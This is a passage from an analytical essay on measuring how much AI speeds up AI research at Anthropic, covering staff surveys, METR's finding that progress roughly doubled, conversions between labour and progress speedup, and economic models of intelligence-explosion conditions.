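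If this were true, Greenblatt's median for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to 1.3 years away, mostly because he would learn that AI was already more capable than he had thought, and only a little because he would expect faster progress.

The AI Futures Project's three-parameter formula gives a smaller shift than Greenblatt's, which is about 32 months. Greenblatt guessed that research engineering alone was going 1.75x as fast. Raising today's coding speedup from 1.75x to 4x raises the excess over 1x from 0.75 to 3. That is two doublings, which take ten months at Kokotajlo's pace of five months per doubling. Two doublings would take 32 months only if each took 16, so someone who expects the speedup to grow slowly has more reason to update on a high reading.

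Greenblatt's own best guess for the speedup of all work was about 1.55x, with low confidence. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would also say something closer to 1.5x than 4x. Anthropic had published almost nothing about what it asked or how long people spent answering, so respondents may have estimated something else, such as how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI, including tasks that were only worth doing because AI made them quick.

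These are good reasons to discount 4x, but they don't establish 1.55x, which rests mainly on Greenblatt's impression of what informed employees believe. He called for a careful survey of these employees to replace it.

Evidence from later in 2026 suggests that 1.55x was too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, but that Anthropic's estimate in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card was 1.5x or more by September. By Greenblatt's formula, a 1.5x speedup in progress implies a labour speedup of about 2.8x.

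METR's October estimate that progress had roughly doubled implies 5.3x by the same formula, if AI caused all of the increase. Going from 1.55x to 5.3x in six months would require the excess over 1x to double every two months. Starting from Kwa's 2.5x in the second quarter, it would have to double about every three months, which is easier to believe.

Cotra inferred a speedup of 4x to 9x, or perhaps 10x, from the same METR report, and notes that Anthropic's staff now informally estimate theirs at about 12x. The agreement gives Cotra's estimate some support because the staff's figure doesn't depend on the pace of progress. But informal answers have all the weaknesses of the formal polls, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so METR could not publish it.

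### Which measure could separate the paths?

None of the measures is accurate enough to distinguish a 4.2x speedup from a 2.1x speedup by its level alone. In METR's first trial, the developers' perceived speedup was about 1.5 times the actual one, and the wording of METR's value questions changes the median by a factor of up to 1.4. Multiplied together, these errors come to a factor of 2.1, slightly more than the twofold gap between the paths. For Anthropic's poll, the reported 4x is 2.6 times Greenblatt's 1.55x.

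Growth is more useful because a constant bias largely cancels out. Labour speedup grows 2.6-fold in a year on the fast path and 1.3-fold on the slow one. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula with w = 0.5, merged code per person would have to grow about 7-fold on the fast path but only 1.7-fold on the slow one. The two paths remain distinguishable for any w from 0.3 to 0.7, because the required growth is 4- to 25-fold on the fast path and 1.5- to 2.5-fold on the slow one.

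Anthropic's merged code rose from 2.5 times the baseline in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. That is 3.2-fold growth in half a year, whereas the slow path implies at most 1.5-fold. The slow path fits this data only if the amount of code per unit of useful work more than doubled between those quarters. Kwa thinks wordier code contributed little to the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025.

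Kwa's conversion gives working speed, and both paths grow more slowly when measured in working speed than in staff. The rise in merged code then exceeds what both paths predict. The slow path looks wrong in either unit, but a modeller would need to recalibrate the starting automation share and the weight on labour before concluding that the fast path is right.

| Measure | Latest estimate | Likely error | Could it separate the paths within a year? |
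|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trial | 1.04x to 1.22x for coding | Too low | No, because more people refuse to work without AI as it improves |
| METR's survey | 1.4x to 2x in value | Too high | Yes, if the same people answer the same questions again |
| Anthropic's staff surveys | 4x | Too high | Only if Anthropic keeps the sample and wording fixed |
| Epoch AI's Codex data | 8.2% of days above 24 hours | Too high | No, because the data don't give an average speedup |
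| Merged code, with Kwa's conversion | 2.5x | Too high if the code is padded, too low if AI also helps with other work | Yes, by its growth |

A trial could also measure growth in the speedup directly by comparing this year's AI with last year's instead of with no AI. Fewer developers would refuse to take part, since nobody would have to write everything by hand. The trial would not measure the total speedup, but that isn't needed to tell the paths apart.

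### Metrics that would do better

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. One is staff surveys, and several others would fill gaps in the evidence above.

The most useful addition would be a record of how researchers spend their time. Software could classify what is on their screens as, for example, writing code, designing experiments or reviewing AI output. In Kwa's equations, the share of time now spent coding determines ε, so measuring it could considerably narrow the range of 3.4x to 6.0x if merged code reaches 20 times the baseline. The record would not give w, because nobody can go back and track a researcher's week in 2024, but old calendars and project records might give a rough figure.

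Time records would also show whether people have become the bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. A modeller who counted agent hours as labour would calculate a sevenfold speedup, which is far too high if much of the output goes unread. The software would miss time spent thinking away from a screen, and employees may object to the monitoring.

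Chan and colleagues also recommend trials that compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks. These could cover choosing ideas and interpreting results, which METR's coding trials did not. If AI alone did as well as the mixed teams, that would be strong evidence for a high automation share. But such trials are expensive, and the participants' skill will vary from year to year, so a small change in the gap between AI alone and mixed teams would be weak evidence of a trend.

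The remaining candidates are figures that companies already have or could compile from their accounts: the number of researchers, the amount of compute used to run AI internally, and compute's share of research spending. Companies could easily report these every quarter, but each can change for reasons unrelated to automation. Compute's share rises whenever a company buys more chips. Headcount may grow until automation is nearly complete, because researchers become more valuable while their work is what limits progress. A company that kept hiring researchers through 2027 could therefore be on either path.

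## Measuring whether AI progress itself has sped up

Speeding up labour a lot may speed up AI progress only a little, so progress has to be measured separately. In the most direct measurement so far, an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR's longer list, which includes separate metrics for pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of its speedup, and forecasts for a future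 model.

METR used the unreleased models' benchmark scores and the date each model became available to most employees. Those dates put released and unreleased models on one timeline, which matters because a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public still sees the previous generation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

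METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

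METR took no payment beyond free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

### From index scores to a speedup

METR based its public estimate on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It calculated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of short LessWrong posts, redraws METR's graph and puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

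| Analysis | Progress speedup |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7x |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the error within one way of analysing the data, and other ways give speedups as low as 1.1x. Taken alone, the interval would make a true speedup of 1.3x very unlikely, since that is more than two standard errors below 1.9x on a log scale. A modeller testing rival settings against METR's result should therefore use the wider range across analyses.

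One such choice is whether to allow a sudden jump. When Claude Mythos Preview appeared in spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that it represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke or an unusually large training run, which would bring future gains forward without changing the long-run pace. Later internal models also lie above the old trend, which is evidence against a jump alone.

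A jump combined with a smaller acceleration still fits. In dprkay's version, scores jumped with Mythos and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. From a base rate of 15 points a year, a jump of about 4 points followed by growth at 1.63 times that rate gives the same total after a year as steady growth at 1.9 times. After that, the gap between the two accounts grows by only about 4 points a year, so it would take another 20 months or so to reach 7 points, the width of Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro.

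The ratio also depends on the baseline. If AI was already helping researchers in 2025, the baseline includes some of that help and the ratio understates AI's total contribution. If Anthropic was unusually slow in that period, as METR considers possible, the ratio overstates it. News coverage often omits these details. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) compares Anthropic's pace with its pace a year ago, but METR's baseline is a 19-month average. METR's figure also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's benchmarks for these are increasingly saturated.

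METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The 1.4x figure is a good starting point for forecasting the industry frontier, while 1.9x is better for studying progress within one company.

### How METR assigned the cause

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. By this estimate, if progress is twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so AI alone would give a speedup of about 1.8x.

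The public part of the argument consists mainly of ruling out other explanations. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so bigger training runs can't explain why progress did, though they still contribute to it. METR also asked staff for their explanations, and not all of them named AI. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor, according to dprkay. Another favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

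The public argument works by elimination, so it must consider every alternative, but it omits a serious one, compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers this a likely driver of the acceleration. Greenblatt's formula gives the increase in compute that would be needed. If software supplies two thirds of progress, it must improve 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double. With an exponent of 0.45 on research compute, and no change in labour, this requires 2.5^(1/0.45), or about 7.7 times as much research compute as on the old trend. Explaining half of the acceleration would take about 3.5 times as much.

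Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, but that average doesn't show whether growth has sped up. Steady growth in research compute only sustains a steady pace of progress, so outsiders would need to know whether the part spent on experiments grew faster after October 2025 than before.

METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025, but that AI explains most of it now. If the scores have followed one straight line since October 2025, AI's contribution must have grown at about the same rate as the other causes' contribution faded. That would be a coincidence, though it is possible, and the data are noisy enough to hide some bends in the line.

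There is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's progress accelerated, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence about why. Figures for the acceleration at each stage of training would help, because if AI is the cause, progress should have sped up most in the stages where AI does most of the work. METR published no such figures. It did report that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

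### An acceleration that automation did not cause

AI capabilities had already accelerated once, in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Epoch AI published the evidence in April 2026, after fitting eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of capability. Each time, it fitted the curves to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted the next six months.

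Three of the four measures had accelerated: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a log scale, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines fit the data best overall, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

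It could not isolate a single cause either, because within a few months developers had started using more reinforcement learning, letting models generate long chains of reasoning, and spending more compute on each answer. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three that did show acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

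*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger began in 2024, uses this history to challenge METR's explanation. The 2024 break was mainly in OpenAI's trend, which became roughly twice as steep. Anthropic's trend did not break this way until late 2025, when it also became about twice as steep. Each company's trend doubled in steepness once, so the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it originally was. Anthropic's doubling may simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year late.

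This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4x well. Anthropic's competitors also have strong coding agents, so if these were the main cause, we would expect those companies to have sped up by a similar amount. But METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist did not, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. METR's concession about late 2025 is also consistent with both causes.

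Future data can help distinguish between the two explanations. If a late gain from reinforcement learning explains the speedup, Anthropic's index scores should keep rising at about the present rate, and OpenAI's trend shouldn't break a second time. If growing help from AI explains it, both companies' trends should get steeper.

### Anthropic's own estimate in August

Three months earlier, in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had put the figure slightly lower, writing that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic also lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating and no longer registered improvements.

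The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a value above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

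METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two organisations disagreed more about presentation than about numbers. Anthropic was estimating how much faster its research was than it would have been without AI. METR's figure of a 2x speedup, 80% of it due to AI, gives about 1.8x on that measure, which is also below 2x.

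A threshold at exactly 2x makes small differences look important. If a company estimates 1.9x, with an error of 30% in either direction, it can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold. Publishing the estimate, its error range and the probability of having crossed would be more informative.

Anthropic's reports had nevertheless become more useful. METR (2026) reviewed the February edition and objected that its argument did not consider that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. By August, the size of that acceleration was a central question.

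### Cotra's extrapolation

On 6 November, the day after METR's assessment, Ajeya Cotra argued that its result points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. The argument in Cotra's essay has five steps:

1. AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.
2. Better algorithms must therefore be arriving two to three times as fast.
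3. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast.
4. Because the easy ideas run out sooner, the labour speedup needed today is perhaps 10x.
5. As AI improves, it will speed up researchers still more, and they will improve AI still faster.

If this acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

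The first step depends on how much of the acceleration METR attributes to AI. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4x acceleration, its contribution is 1.32x, which requires a labour speedup of about 2x under Greenblatt's formula. If AI were the only cause, METR's full range of 1.1x to 2.9x would require a labour speedup of between 1.3x and almost 12x.

Most modellers would accept the second step. The third depends on an exponent on labour that nobody has measured well. Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. If software supplies two thirds of progress, doubling the overall pace requires a labour speedup of 21x with an exponent of 0.3, or 3.7x with an exponent of 0.7. Cotra's 4x to 9x is near the bottom of that range.

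Cotra's fourth step also weakens the fifth. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI's help must keep increasing just to hold progress at its new pace. Compounding requires it to increase even faster. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

To illustrate how compounding would look in the data, suppose that every 29 points gained on Anthropic's index, about a year's gain at the present rate, doubles the pace of progress. This rule is invented for the example and is not Cotra's model.

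| Months after October 2026 | Points gained at a steady pace | Points gained with compounding |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 15 | 18 |
| 9 | 22 | 31 |
| 12 | 29 | 49 |

Under this rule, the score becomes infinite after 17 months. The two columns differ by about 7 points after eight months, so an index with an error like Epoch AI's could distinguish them by the summer of 2027. If doubling the pace takes 58 points instead of 29, the gap reaches the same size after about a year, and the score becomes infinite after 35 months. The scores so far look more like one break followed by a straight line than a continuous upward curve. However, dprkay suspects that the index tends to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

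Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but now argues that people are updating too far on them. METR measured how AI affects AI research, and whether automated AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence is a separate dispute. People with long timelines often expect that step to be slow because AI companies would need data from fields outside AI research. METR's assessment contains no evidence about this, so it shouldn't change the views of people whose doubts are about that step.

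The AI Futures Project treats that step as one more milestone of AI research. Its forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will at least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. These people had the same public evidence, so their dates differ mostly because they make different assumptions about later steps.

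### Measuring labour and progress together

Cotra inferred a labour speedup from a progress speedup. Others convert in the opposite direction, and their conversions disagree widely. The simplest way to compare them is to assume that progress speedup is a power of labour speedup:

progress speedup = (labour speedup)^a

a = ln(progress speedup) / ln(labour speedup)

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt estimates that a 4x labour speedup would speed up progress by 1.75x, so a is 0.56 / 1.39, or 0.40. Greenblatt reads the AI Futures Model as implying that doubling the rate of progress takes an 8x labour speedup, which gives 0.33. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that a doubling would take roughly ten times the labour speedup it observed. Its staff had reported 4x, so a doubling would take about 40x, which gives 0.19. The table shows the prediction from each exponent.

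| Conversion | a | Progress at 2x labour | At 5x | At 12x | At 40x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 0.40 | 1.3x | 1.9x | 2.7x | 4.4x |
| AI Futures Model, as Greenblatt reads it | 0.33 | 1.3x | 1.7x | 2.3x | 3.4x |
| Anthropic | 0.19 | 1.1x | 1.4x | 1.6x | 2.0x |

Suppose that AI caused all of the acceleration METR measured, which it estimated at 1.5x to 2.8x. If an independent study found a labour speedup of 5x, that would count against Anthropic's conversion, which predicts an acceleration of only 1.4x. At 40x, only Anthropic's conversion would give a prediction inside METR's interval. At 12x, the figure Anthropic's staff now give informally, all three predictions fall inside the interval, so the two measurements together would not rule out any of the conversions.

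A labour speedup of 2x would be the most interesting result, because all three conversions would then predict that AI progress had sped up by less than 1.5x. Either all three underestimate how much labour matters, or something other than AI caused much of the acceleration. Measuring the labour speedup therefore also tests METR's attribution, which outsiders can't do with index scores alone.

The exponent also matters for forecasts. Each doubling of labour speedup raises the pace of progress by 32% under Greenblatt's conversion but by only 14% under Anthropic's. Two people who both expect labour speedup to double again soon could therefore disagree about whether the feedback loop is strong enough to compound.

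Such a test works only if the two measurements are independent. Cotra's 10x can't help to estimate a, because it was calculated from METR's progress figure and an assumed exponent, and would only give that exponent back. A progress speedup that a company calculates from its own staff survey has the same problem. The staff's 12x is independent of the index, but survey bias affects it strongly. Paired with the 1.8x that METR attributes to AI, it gives an exponent of 0.24, not far from Anthropic's. If staff overstate the speedup by a factor of 2.6, as Greenblatt's estimate implied for the spring poll, the true figure is 4.6x and the exponent is 0.39, almost the same as Greenblatt's.

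A single power law is also a simplification. The formula behind Greenblatt's conversion adds a part that AI doesn't speed up:

progress speedup = 2/3 × (labour speedup)^0.55 + 1/3

The last term is the contribution from larger training runs. At a labour speedup of 1.6x, the formula gives progress of 1.2x, the same conversion that Todd used in the spring, which implies that the exponent a is 0.38. At 40x, it gives progress of 5.4x, and a is 0.46. If a shortage of compute for experiments holds research back more than the formula assumes, a falls as labour speeds up instead of rising. A pair measured at 5x therefore doesn't reliably predict progress at 40x, but a series of pairs would show whether the exponent is changing.

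The formula describes progress at one moment and leaves out diminishing returns. Index scores cover a year or more, during which the easier ideas run out, so an exponent calculated from them will probably be lower than the formula's.

The dates have to match too, because research done today improves a model that may not finish training for months. By assuming a ten-week delay, dprkay gets a slightly steeper recent trend. Suppose progress has doubled, and the labour speedup is 5x now but was 2x six months ago. Pairing the doubling with today's labour figure gives an exponent of 0.43, while using the earlier figure gives 1.0. If a company surveyed the same staff every quarter and published the results beside the index score and the date each model became available internally, outsiders could try several delays and see which fits best.

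## Which measurements bear on takeoff speed after automation

People who agree that AI will do all AI research by 2029 can still disagree about whether superintelligence will follow within months or take decades. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, so a takeoff of a few months would have to come almost entirely from better software on the chips a company already has. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether AI can keep speeding up software research while compute stays fixed.

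### When progress keeps accelerating on fixed compute

Forethought explains the condition with a toy model. An AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double AI's efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after 8 months. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because each doubling also gives the company twice as many AI researchers.

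Outside the toy model, Forethought uses a single number, r, for how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If R is all the research done so far, software efficiency S is R^r. Once AI does all the research on fixed compute, the research done each month is proportional to S, which gives:

R′ = S = R^r, so R′/R = R^(r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. The growth rate R′/R then rises as research accumulates, and S accelerates with it. If r is below 1, growth slows. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings get 35% longer each time at r = 0.7 and 37% shorter at r = 3.

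Software progress can still be fast when r is below 1, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software efficiency rises 32-fold in about ten months. An r above 1 can't last forever, because software must eventually approach some limit. Forethought doubts that the limit is close, partly because companies already train AI with about 100 times as many operations as a person's brain performs while they grow up.

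### The same condition in terms of research taste

In the AI Futures Model, most of the acceleration after the Automated Coder milestone comes from improvements in AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments. Taste alone is enough to make progress accelerate if it improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Whether it does depends on how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median researcher does, how fast AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how much extra research each further software gain requires.

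With Lifland's December 2025 settings, 38% of runs met the condition. In the median run, which did not, each doubling of the research speedup would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in Forethought's formula. In the older takeoff model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, equivalent to an r of about 2. Only 17% of Lifland's runs had doubling times that shrank at least that fast.

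Runs that fail the condition can still have a fast takeoff, because the full model also adds compute and further coding gains. In Lifland's runs, superintelligence arrived within a year of the Automated Coder 26% of the time and within three years 43% of the time. He raised these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

In the model, early automation is fairly strongly linked to fast takeoff. Among runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% were more aggressive than the *AI 2027* model, about twice the share among all runs. The date a superhuman coder arrives is weaker evidence about takeoff speed for someone who doubts that coding and research taste improve together.

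The December results predate the August 2026 change that added retraining time. That change slows takeoff somewhat with both Lifland's and Kokotajlo's settings. If a training run takes two months (an invented figure), and two successive doublings would otherwise take 12 days and then 8, the first can't speed up the second, because the AIs doing the research stay the same until the run ends. Forecasters who agree on r can therefore still disagree about takeoff speed if one expects companies to retrain every month and the other expects them to retrain twice a year.

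### Conditions that use today's data

Two economics papers from 2026 state the condition in quantities that people can estimate before AI has automated all research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort and by how many points a software gain adds. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. They set r at 1 because they assume that software efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. A tenfold software gain adds about 15 points, and those points together have to raise research effort tenfold for the product to reach 1, which gives their threshold of about 15% per point.

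Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the actual effect, about 9%, falls short of the threshold, but this depends heavily on their assumption that software efficiency only triples each year. At the sixfold rate in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, r would be 1.6 and the threshold would fall to 9.4%. At tenfold, another estimate they cite, the threshold would be about 7%, and progress would already be sustaining its own acceleration. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume, which would bring r back down. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

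The calculation so far leaves out the money that AI earns. In NBER Working Paper 35155, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues treat AI as one part of an economy-wide network of feedback loops. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a researcher using this method estimates how strongly each input, such as software, chips or data, speeds up the growth of every other input, and arranges the estimates in a matrix. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, is above 1.

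In the simplest case, the loops' strengths add together. For example, a software loop with a hypothetical strength of 0.7 would die out on its own, but loops through revenue, chips and data with a hypothetical combined strength of 0.4 would bring the total to 1.1. These economic loops are slower, since a company has to earn the money and install the chips, so they matter more for a takeoff that lasts years than for one that lasts months.

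Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to using one number for software, because this implies that enough weak AIs can replace a strong one. No number of first-year computer science students, he argues, would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore has two conditions, and both must hold:

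efficiency growth / research input growth > 1

shrinkage of the human-only share / ((1 − σ) × research input growth) > 1

Efficiency here means how much work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. The human-only share is the fraction of research tasks that AI can't do. σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks hold research back. If only the share of automated tasks rises, the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks.

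Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grows 2.4-fold, which gives 1.07 for the efficiency condition. The other ratio is 3.45, well above 1. This second estimate relies on METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths in its suite, which imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The 60% figure may be too optimistic, because METR's timed tasks are mostly easy to check, and the last tasks left to humans in AI research may be those that depend on judgment.

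Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and in another 37% only efficiency fell short. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges reflect noisy data from earlier years. The simulations are more useful for showing that the growth rate of efficiency matters most. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

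The model leaves out compute for experiments and represents AI with better taste than any human only as a gain in efficiency, so it can't settle the disputes about substitution and taste.

### Returns to research effort

Most published estimates of r divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. The table gives central estimates and what each would imply after full automation. Davidson and Houlden's figure comes from the 2025 Forethought report *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and Tadepalli lists it beside the others.

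| Field | Who estimated it | r | Range | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Linear programming | Epoch AI | 1.1 | | 0.94 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.89 |
| Computer vision | Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 0.82 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 | 0.72 |
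| Solvers for logic problems | Epoch AI | 3.5 | | 0.61 |

Language models are the most relevant field and the only one in the table whose entire range is above 1. Yet Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise. Forethought's best guess for r is 1 to 4, which is higher than most of the table because it includes allowances for improvements after training and for new capabilities, each of which might double r. Those allowances are judgments, and they move the estimate from a borderline case to a strong explosion.

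A more basic problem is that compute grew throughout the periods behind the AI estimates. The two invented settings from earlier reproduce the same past, but compute matters more in one and labour matters more in the other. In both, software improves fivefold a year while staff doubles, so dividing one growth rate by the other gives an r of 2.3. After full automation on fixed compute, however, the relevant figure is α/β, which is 0.4 in the compute-heavy setting and 1.2 in the labour-heavy one, so the same history is compatible with both a fizzle and an explosion.

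Software gains during a period of flat compute could distinguish the compute-heavy setting from the labour-heavy one, but slowly. If compute froze today and staff kept doubling, software would improve 3.5-fold in the first year under the compute-heavy setting and 4.0-fold under the labour-heavy one, then 2.3-fold and 3.1-fold in the second year. Published estimates of software growth differ by far more than these two settings do. There is also no such period to study at the frontier, since the total stock of AI chips is still growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

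Companies may have better data in their own records, because some research teams probably kept the same compute budget while their staff grew. Comparing those teams with others could give an early estimate, though it would be biased if managers gave extra compute to projects that were already going well.

### Can labour replace compute for experiments?

If AI researchers become abundant while compute stays fixed, progress depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Better-designed experiments might need less compute, but at some point researchers have to test their ideas. Economists measure how well labour can replace compute with the elasticity of substitution, σ. (Tadepalli uses the same letter for substitution between tasks.) If σ is above 1, a shortage of compute never stops progress, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits the rate of progress.

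Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. These data give a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model. Such experiments became more expensive as models grew, and the estimated σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

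The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

The choice between the versions matters more than the exact value of r. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed 1. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.9 for language models gives 1.04, which is barely enough. If σ is below 1, sustained acceleration requires discoveries to make later ones so much easier that progress would keep accelerating even with a human staff of constant size, which Whitfill and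 Wu consider fairly implausible.

Even then, the temporary acceleration could be large. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that unlimited superintelligent labour would multiply the pace of software progress by about 30 if σ is 0.83. At first, that would compress a year of progress into 12 days. Davidson later accepted an argument that σ should be higher because the ratio of compute to labour has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck, though he found it less convincing for frontier-sized experiments.

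The most direct test would be to restrict researchers' compute and measure how much less they achieve. The size of the cut is crucial. The table shows how much research output remains when compute is cut and labour is unchanged, assuming that the two start with equal weight.

| σ | Half the compute | A tenth | A hundredth | Maximum speedup from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 73% | 46% | 35% | None |
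| 1 | 71% | 32% | 10% | None |
| 0.83 | 70% | 28% | 6% | 32x |
| 0.67 | 69% | 23% | 3% | 4x |

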